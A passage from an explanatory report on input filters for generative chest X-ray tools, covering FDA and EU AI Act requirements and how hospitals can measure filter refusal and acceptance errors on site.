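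Guidance on AI-enabled devices in general is also unfinished. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends how to manage these devices and apply to market them, is still a nonbinding draft. The agency's agenda lists the final version among its "B-list" topics.

A manufacturer could still use a filter as part of its evidence. National Law Review suggests that tests of a generative device might examine whether it stays within its stated purpose. For a chest X-ray tool, the results could include how many knee X-rays, CT slices and photographs the complete device refuses, and how many valid chest X-rays it refuses. Having a filter proves little, since several of the filters described above accept a large share of off-topic images. Even a perfect filter would not be evidence that the model reads chest X-rays correctly.

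The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes plans in which a manufacturer specifies certain changes in advance and how it will test them, so that it doesn't have to apply again for each one. Resetting the filter's threshold at each new hospital by a fixed procedure might suit such a plan. A new encoder would be harder to include because it can change which images the filter confuses.

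Cybersecurity has the firmest rules. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, along with a list of each device's software components. A filter built on a downloaded encoder adds components to that list, and the plan should address the attacks described earlier.

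### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

Robustness includes coping as well as possible with errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. A filter that sends a mislabelled knee X-ray to a person could form part of such a plan. The cybersecurity requirements explicitly include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A filter based on the original CLIP would be poor evidence of meeting them, because Schlarmann and colleagues found that this encoder has almost no resistance to images altered in this way. The article sets no numerical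 limits, so a provider has to justify its error rates for the intended use.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A hospital that buys a tool before the duties apply can still ask the supplier for the same measurements.

### What to measure on site

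Published error rates are a poor guide to how a filter will perform at a particular hospital, because a change in how the hospital saves images can alone greatly alter the refusal rate. The operator needs error rates measured on its own inputs before relying on the filter.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Share and kind of off-topic inputs | Have people check a random sample of everything that arrives |
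| Wrong refusals | Run valid images through the filter, with separate results for each scanner, site and age group |
| Wrong acceptances | Test the likely mistakes, such as knees, CT slices, side views and screenshots |
| Rare anatomy | Collect known cases and check both the filter's decision and the model's text |
| False reports | Send off-topic images through the whole tool and count how many produce a plausible report |
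| Resistance to deception | Test added words and altered pixels, especially if the public can upload images |
| Response to refusals | Record delays, overrides, repeated uploads and changed headers |
| Privacy | Check which embeddings and patient details the system stores, and try to match them with reports |

The hospital can collect many of these figures before anyone depends on the tool by running the filter silently while staff compare its decisions with the images. Huang and colleagues' silent test of the pneumothorax system covered 97,651 X-ray examinations.

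Wrong acceptances are harder to count than wrong refusals, because when off-topic inputs are rare, it takes a large random sample of accepted images to estimate how many got through. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, the filter accepted 9,445 images, of which 40 were off-topic. A random sample of 1,000 accepted images would contain about four of them, and the total estimated from those four could be anywhere from about 10 to 97.

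Operators can measure known mistakes more clearly with planted test images. By regularly sending knee X-rays through a test copy of the tool, an operator can measure how many pass without waiting for staff to mislabel one. The test copy should have the same filter, thresholds and drafting model as the real tool, but no connection to patient records. Planted images only cover kinds of input that someone has thought of, so the random checks are still necessary.

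After launch, a change in the refusal rate can be an early warning. Suppose the filter normally refuses 5% of images, and new scanner settings raise this to 8%. A hospital with 200 images a day would see about 16 refusals a day instead of 10, which is within the usual daily variation. Over a week, it would see about 112 instead of 70, a difference far too large to be chance.

A stable refusal rate is less informative about wrong acceptances. If only one image in 1,000 is off-topic, the filter could start accepting every off-topic image and the overall refusal rate would hardly change. The operator therefore has to repeat the planted tests on a schedule and whenever the encoder, drafting model, scanners or the way the hospital saves its images changes.
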